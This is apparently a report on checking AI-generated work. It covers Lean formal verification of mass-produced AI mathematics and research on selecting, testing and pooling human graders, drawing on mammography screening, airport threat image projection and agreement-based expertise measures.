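In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than referees could check the way they did for First Proof. There, thirty mathematicians spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of one person's time for each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 working days.

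OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error that had spread to all three results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also reports that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which it describes as normal in research mathematics. These counts date from four days after the release and include only errors found by then.

For 42% of the solutions, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program rejects the proof unless each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A year earlier, such proofs were seldom available for hard problems. In Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison, the best openly available system for writing formal proofs solved under 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini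 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of a sample of them in ordinary prose.

Machine checking removes most of the work on which the graders described above made mistakes. Graders no longer have to follow a long calculation to find a wrong sign, or know the literature to decide whether a cited result is true. A model can't skip a step by calling it standard or rely on a theorem that doesn't exist, because every result it uses must have its own checked proof. The checker's accuracy also doesn't decline over time or when errors are rare.

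The grader still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Lean checks the theorem as written, and a slightly different theorem may be much easier to prove. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because those include no negative numbers. Someone who copies a formula from a paper without allowing for this may state a different claim. An extra condition can also weaken a theorem, and if the conditions contradict one another, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

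First Proof's referees found the same kind of error in proofs written in ordinary prose. In June, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the geometry problem asked for. On a problem about operator algebras, the Princeton system invented a definition of the central concept and worked from that. If either had been a valid Lean proof, the checker would have accepted it, because the proof itself would contain no error. Referees had to know the intended theorem and the real definition to see that the systems had answered different questions.

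Some of the faults in the physics benchmarks were also of this type. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions it used, and the answers differ by a factor of four. Writing the question formally would have forced its author to choose a convention, but readers might still have assumed the other one.

A proof checker also can't assess credit, novelty or clarity. In First Proof's June round, three systems solved a geometry problem by closely following a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. Two never cited it, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the proof. One of the referees was evidently Schwartz, who was shocked at the omission. Formalizing the proof would not have changed its validity or given him more credit.

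People have much less left to check when they settle the formal statements before any model starts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Specialists need to compare each formal statement with the original conjecture only once, and can then accept any number of machine-checked proofs of it. In the first test of five models, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four solved none.

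When a model writes its own formal statements as well as the proofs, people have to make this comparison for every result. It takes less time than refereeing a proof, but they are still looking for a rare, inconspicuous error in work that is usually right, and people tend to miss the most errors under those conditions. A developer could measure how well specialists do it by dropping a condition from some of the statements and counting how many of the changes they notice.

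## Studies of choosing, checking and combining graders

A developer can test a specialist by removing a condition from a theorem and seeing whether the specialist notices. Breast screening services and airports test their staff in much the same way, because real misses are discovered too rarely and too late to show who is good at the job. Some researchers have looked for ways to compare people when nobody knows the right answers, and others have measured how much accuracy improves when several people judge the same case.

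### Credentials and test scores

Credentials do separate beginners from established practitioners. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, Chen (2016) gave the same difficult mammograms to 59 people who had just started reading for the British screening programme and to 726 experienced readers. The new readers recalled 73% of the women with cancer for further tests, while the experienced readers recalled 86%. The new readers cleared slightly more of the healthy women (85.9% against 83.6%), although the published summary describes this rate, their specificity, as lower.

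If the figures are right, the new readers were worse than the experienced readers at telling cancer from healthy tissue (a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 2.1) and more reluctant to report cancer (a criterion of 0.2, compared with about zero). These two problems call for different training, and neither is apparent from a reader's job title.

Credentials are much less useful for predicting accuracy among people who already do the job. American radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms did not vary significantly with reading volume or years of experience, and experience did not reliably help the developers who reviewed code for security flaws.

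Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested which traits predict who finds rare targets. They had 141 students search for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A T appeared in half of the displays in one version of the task and in a tenth of them in the other. The students also took tests of memory, attention and personality.

| Measure | Correlation with score when targets were rare |
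|---|---|
| Score on the same search when targets were common | 0.67 |
| Visual working memory | 0.29 |
| Vigilance | 0.29 |
| Control of attention | 0.28 |
| Five personality traits | −0.19 to −0.02 |

A short sample of the job predicted performance far better than any general trait. The sample had only 54 scored displays, but it alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in scores on the rare targets. The sample and the job were otherwise identical, so a qualifying test that differs more from the real work would probably predict performance less well.

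A test batch full of errors can show which graders are better, even though it understates the share of errors they will miss when errors are rare.

Students who searched longer before deciding that a display contained no T also did much better on the rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). A developer could therefore record how long graders spend on the outputs they approve. This time would be a rough guide at best to how well they catch mistakes, since people who spent longer on the stem-cell report found only slightly more discrepancies.

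### Judging graders by their consistency

A test needs answers, and for much of the work that developers now want graded, nobody has them. In 2003 David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that does without them, in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. They reasoned that an expert has to respond differently to cases that differ and respond the same way when the same case comes round again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is the ratio of the two:

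CWS = variance between scores for different items ÷ variance between repeated scores for the same item

Suppose three graders each score three reports out of 10, then score them again a few months later.

| | Report 1 (seriously wrong) | Report 2 (small errors) | Report 3 (sound) | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 36 |
| Grader B | 4, 7 | 6, 4 | 5, 8 | 0.3 |
| Grader C | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 36 |

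Grader A's average scores are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 9. The index doubles this to 18 because each average comes from two scores. The repeated scores for each report have a variance of 0.5, so Grader A's index is 18 ÷ 0.5, or 36. Grader B's repeated scores for the same report differ so much that their index is close to zero.

Grader C has the same index as grader A but ranks the reports in exactly the wrong order, perhaps because report 1 is the longest and grader C likes long reports. The index can identify graders who have no stable opinion, but not those who consistently judge the wrong thing. If every grader prefers long reports, they will all score high on the index. A low index is therefore a good reason to reject a grader, but a high one is only a weak reason to hire them.

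Researchers can test the index on tasks where they know the right answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, ranking by the index correlated at 0.46 with ranking by accuracy, and among 12 golfers putting at a target the correlation was 0.68. For the golfers, closeness to the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in descriptions of flying weather. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flying experience. Either the index failed to detect the pilots' expertise, or the task required little expertise.

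Lee et al. (2012) object that the method is slow, because people must judge the same questions repeatedly, and that someone has to know the answers to the questions used to measure discrimination. At the least, someone has to know that the items differ, because a grader who correctly gives three equally good reports the same score would get an index of zero. Repetition is also harder with text than with images. The M-Path pathologists read their slides again after eight months without being told they had seen them before, but a mathematician may well remember a strange proof.

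### Judging graders by their agreement with others

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) suggests choosing the people whose verdicts agree most often with everyone else's. If a grader has probability p of being right, a colleague has probability q, and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q). The same formula applies to a grader scored against an imperfect panel.

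If the colleague is right 70% of the time, a grader who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The better grader agrees more often as long as the colleague is right more than half the time. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the better grader agrees less often, on 42% of cases compared with 48% for the worse one. In practice, a developer would average each grader's agreement with all the others.

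Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of decisions for which they knew the right answers.

| People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 world events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 pairs of cities (which is larger?) | 0.84 |

The best performers made more similar decisions than poor performers, who were wrong in many different ways. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers reliably.

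Choosing graders by how much they agree with others fails on cases that most people get wrong. Kurvers and colleagues found that on these cases, people who agreed more with others were no more likely to be right. If ten graders check 100 outputs, ten of the outputs might contain a subtle error that only one grader can see. If the graders are otherwise equally good, that grader's agreement score will be about nine points below the rest, and a developer using this method would drop that person first. GPT-5 was in this position when it checked the medical chatbots, because it flagged errors that the human graders had missed.

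Training makes such cases more common, since it tends to remove the errors that most graders notice. Requiring graders to be right more than half the time does not prevent this, because they can be right on 90% of outputs and still miss the same errors in the other 10%.

Kurvers and colleagues take one possible remedy from work by Drazen Prelec, which is to ask people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer that is more popular than people predicted may be right even if only a minority gives it. For instance, a mathematician who sees an obscure flaw may predict that most colleagues will miss it.

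Agreement among graders can also be misleading when errors are rare. In the next table, the other graders each catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs, and all graders' mistakes are independent.

| Grader | Agreement when 5% of outputs are wrong | Agreement when 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 87% | 60% |
| Typical (catches 70%, wrongly flags 10%) | 81% | 70% |
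| Excellent (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 87% | 78% |

When few outputs are wrong, a grader who marks everything correct without reading it agrees with the others as often as an excellent grader does, and more often than a typical one. A developer who wants to use agreement should measure it on a batch with plenty of errors. Only 17% of the mammograms showed cancer, which may be one reason the correlation for radiologists was the lowest of the four.

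### PERFORMS

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in Britain must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests them twice a year on sets of 60 cases whose diagnoses are known. Many cases are deliberately difficult, and cancers are far more common than in real screening. Readers get feedback on each case, and those who score well below the others may have their practice reviewed or receive more training.

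Scores on the PERFORMS test are related to performance in real screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, matched the test results of 447 readers with their records from three years of screening. Readers with high sensitivity in real screening had significantly higher AUCs on the test than readers with both low sensitivity and low specificity.

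But among 452 readers in England, cancer detection on the test correlated only weakly (0.18) with cancer detection in real screening. Readers whom the scheme had flagged as unusually weak found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others.

This is partly because the records of real screening are noisy. A reader who screens 4,500 women will find about 35 cancers, but chance alone could put the total anywhere from 24 to 47, so even a perfect test of skill could not predict it closely. For the same reason, a developer may learn less about graders' skill from only the number of real errors each caught in a year than from an afternoon's test.

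It is harder to say whether the scheme makes readers better, because all British readers take part and there is no untested group to compare them with. In 2021 the organisers tried an optional set of cases designed to teach readers which harmless features to leave alone, because false alarms had been increasing. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, report that 317 readers recalled significantly fewer cases in the next regular round than in the one before. The two rounds used different sets, so differences between the cases may explain the drop. Fewer recalls are also an improvement only if readers still report the cancers.

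Developers can give people and models the same test. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* reports that researchers used the PERFORMS test to compare a commercial AI tool with 552 human readers.

### False threats in airport baggage

PERFORMS readers know that they are taking a test, whereas airports hide the test in screeners' normal work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener must check the bag again without the added image. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

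The largest evaluation covers nearly 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, wanted to know how many images it takes to measure a screener's skill. They calculated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

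new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Four times as many images would give 0.9, the level Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects someone's job.

The test became less informative as screeners got better at it. By the last six months they were catching most of the images, so their scores differed less, and it took 189 images to reach 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. A developer who reuses the same planted errors will also need to replace the easiest ones.

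A hundred planted errors per grader may be too many for long pieces of work. If 3% of outputs contain a planted error, a grader has to check more than 3,300 outputs to see 100 of them. That is feasible for short chatbot answers, but not for business reports that take ten hours each.

Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on the false threats predict how well they find real prohibited items. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle such items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, so a screener who scored one standard deviation above average would find about 85%, compared with 79% for an average screener.

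Screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the smuggled items, perhaps because some of the false threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the threat was inside a bag and 65% when it lay among loose items in a tray. Planted errors in a report can look out of place too, and graders who learn to spot them will score well without getting better at finding real errors.

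Buser and colleagues point out that the feedback can also mislead screeners. A screener who learns that an alarm was not caused by a false threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a grader who flags a real error and is told that it was not planted might withdraw the flag. The airport's scores also leave out false alarms, so screeners could raise their scores by pressing the button more often. Developers can avoid this by including outputs they know to be sound.

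Planting targets might also make people better at finding real ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested this against the main alternative, having more than one person check each image. Breast screening services in Australia have two people read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Chen and Howe reproduced this in the laboratory with volunteers who searched for letters or blurred discs. In another condition, only one person read each image, and the volunteers used the time saved to read extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

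With the realistic discs, hits and false alarms were both higher in the planted-target condition, and d′ was about the same. In the experiment with letters, people also took longer to decide that an image contained nothing (23 seconds against 14). Chen and Howe had hoped for better discrimination and concluded that the method was not worth a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers. The result is more encouraging for a developer, because planted errors take the same amount of work as a second reader and also show each grader's miss rate, which a second reader's disagreements do not.

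### How pooling rules trade misses for false alarms

When several graders check the same output, the developer has to decide how many must flag it before it counts as wrong. Suppose three graders each miss 30% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs.

| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses if nobody can see 20% of errors | Misses if all three miss the same errors | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
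|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Majority (two of three) | 21.6% | 23.4% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Any single flag | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% | 27.1% |

If the graders' mistakes are independent, all three miss an error with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. A majority misses it if all three or exactly two graders do, which has probability 0.027 + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 21.6%. The same calculation with 10% in place of 30% gives the false alarm rate under majority vote. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent throughout.

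Majority vote produces fewer misses and false alarms than a single grader, but the improvement is mostly in false alarms. Treating an output as wrong whenever any grader flags it removes nearly all the misses but creates many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the overseer using this rule would have to investigate about 268 correct ones.

The advantage of accepting any flag depends almost entirely on the graders missing errors independently. In the third column, a fifth of the errors are invisible to every grader, and each grader misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% of errors overall, but together they miss 20.2%, compared with 2.7% if their misses were independent. If all three miss the same errors, neither rule helps, and accepting any flag just adds false alarms.

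Different checkers' misses usually overlap to some extent. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe's group on rare targets, in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. The students who inspected spreadsheets in groups also missed more errors than they would have if their misses had been independent.

Procedures can increase the overlap in what graders miss. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains that the second reader of a Scottish mammogram can see the first reader's verdict and name. Graders who can read earlier comments are in the same position. Hiding the first verdict takes no extra work and keeps it from influencing the second, although two people with the same training may still overlook the same things.

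Double reading in breast screening nevertheless increases the number of cancers found by 6% to 15%, according to RSNA. Using a third person only to settle disagreements gives the same result as a full majority vote with fewer readings. With the graders above and 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, the first two would disagree on about 182 outputs, so this would take about 2,182 readings instead of 3,000. An extra reading may still not be worth doing if it seldom changes what anyone does with the output.

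If only two graders are available and they disagree, the developer could accept the more confident one's answer, a method Koriat (2012) calls maximum-confidence slating. It often does better than either person alone, but it can do substantially worse on questions that most people get wrong, because people tend to be most confident in the popular answer.

### Why similar accuracy matters

In 2015 Max Wolf and colleagues used several rules to pool radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. Pooling detected more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than single radiologists did, and it outperformed the best radiologist in each group. A year later, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues showed with breast and skin cancer data that pooling beats the best doctor in a group only when the doctors are about equally accurate. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral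 radiographs* describes the same pattern, and *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports it for people who discuss their decisions.

The reason is that two weaker graders can outvote a stronger one. If one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. Under independence, two equally good colleagues improve on the best grader only if:

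(odds that a colleague is right)² > odds that the best grader is right

A grader who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the colleagues need odds better than 3 to 1, or more than 75% accuracy, for a vote to improve on that grader's verdict. Combining an expert's vote with those of cheaper graders can therefore make the result less accurate. The developer can prevent this by giving the expert's vote more weight, but only if they know who the expert is.

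Testing people and pooling the answers of those who score well avoids much of the difficulty. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, selecting people with a screening test improved accuracy modestly, and averaging their answers improved it further.

Choosing similar people may make their mistakes overlap more. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) found a conflict between individual accuracy and group diversity in simulations, where changes that made individuals less accurate also made groups more diverse. Accuracy mattered more in the four sets of decisions that Kurvers and colleagues studied in 2019, where groups of three whose members usually agreed made better majority decisions than groups whose members often disagreed. However, those data contained few cases that most people got wrong,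 and diversity is most valuable in such cases.

### One subspecialist or several generalists

If a subspecialist charges three times as much as a generalist, the difficulty model used earlier for experts and novices can show which is better value. In the table below, the subspecialist has an ability of 2 and each generalist an ability of 0. Each grader wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, the generalists' verdicts are independent, and an output counts as flagged if any grader flags it.

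| Difficulty of the error | Subspecialist catches | Three generalists catch | Generalists needed to match the subspecialist | Sound outputs that this many would wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 2 | 19% |
| 0 | 88.1% | 87.5% | 4 | 34% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.9% | 5 | 41% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 13.6% | 7 | 52% |

Generalists are the cheaper way to catch easy errors if the developer can tolerate more false alarms. At difficulty 0, three generalists cost the same as the subspecialist and catch almost as many errors, but they wrongly flag 27% of sound outputs instead of 10%. On harder errors, the subspecialist is better value even at three times a generalist's price. Majority vote would cut the generalists' false alarms, but they would then catch only 18% of errors at difficulty 1 and less than 1% at difficulty 3.

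The result depends heavily on the gap in ability. The gap was only 0.62 between the general pathologists and the skin specialists in M-Path. With a gap of that size, two independent generalists would match one specialist at every level of difficulty, so a specialist who charged three times as much would be poor value if the only goal were to catch errors.

Graders are least likely to miss errors independently of one another when the errors are ones for which developers want a subspecialist, because people who lack the same piece of knowledge will all miss an error that depends on it. In the *EduPanel* study, for example, none of the 12 experienced teachers noticed the mistake in the biology video. If each teacher had even a 20% chance of noticing it, independent of the others, at least one would have noticed it 93% of the time.

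A developer can combine generalists and subspecialists by having the generalists read everything and a subspecialist recheck whatever they flag. This removes most of the false alarms at a modest cost, but the subspecialist will never see an error that all the generalists missed. The subspecialist also has to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to find those errors.
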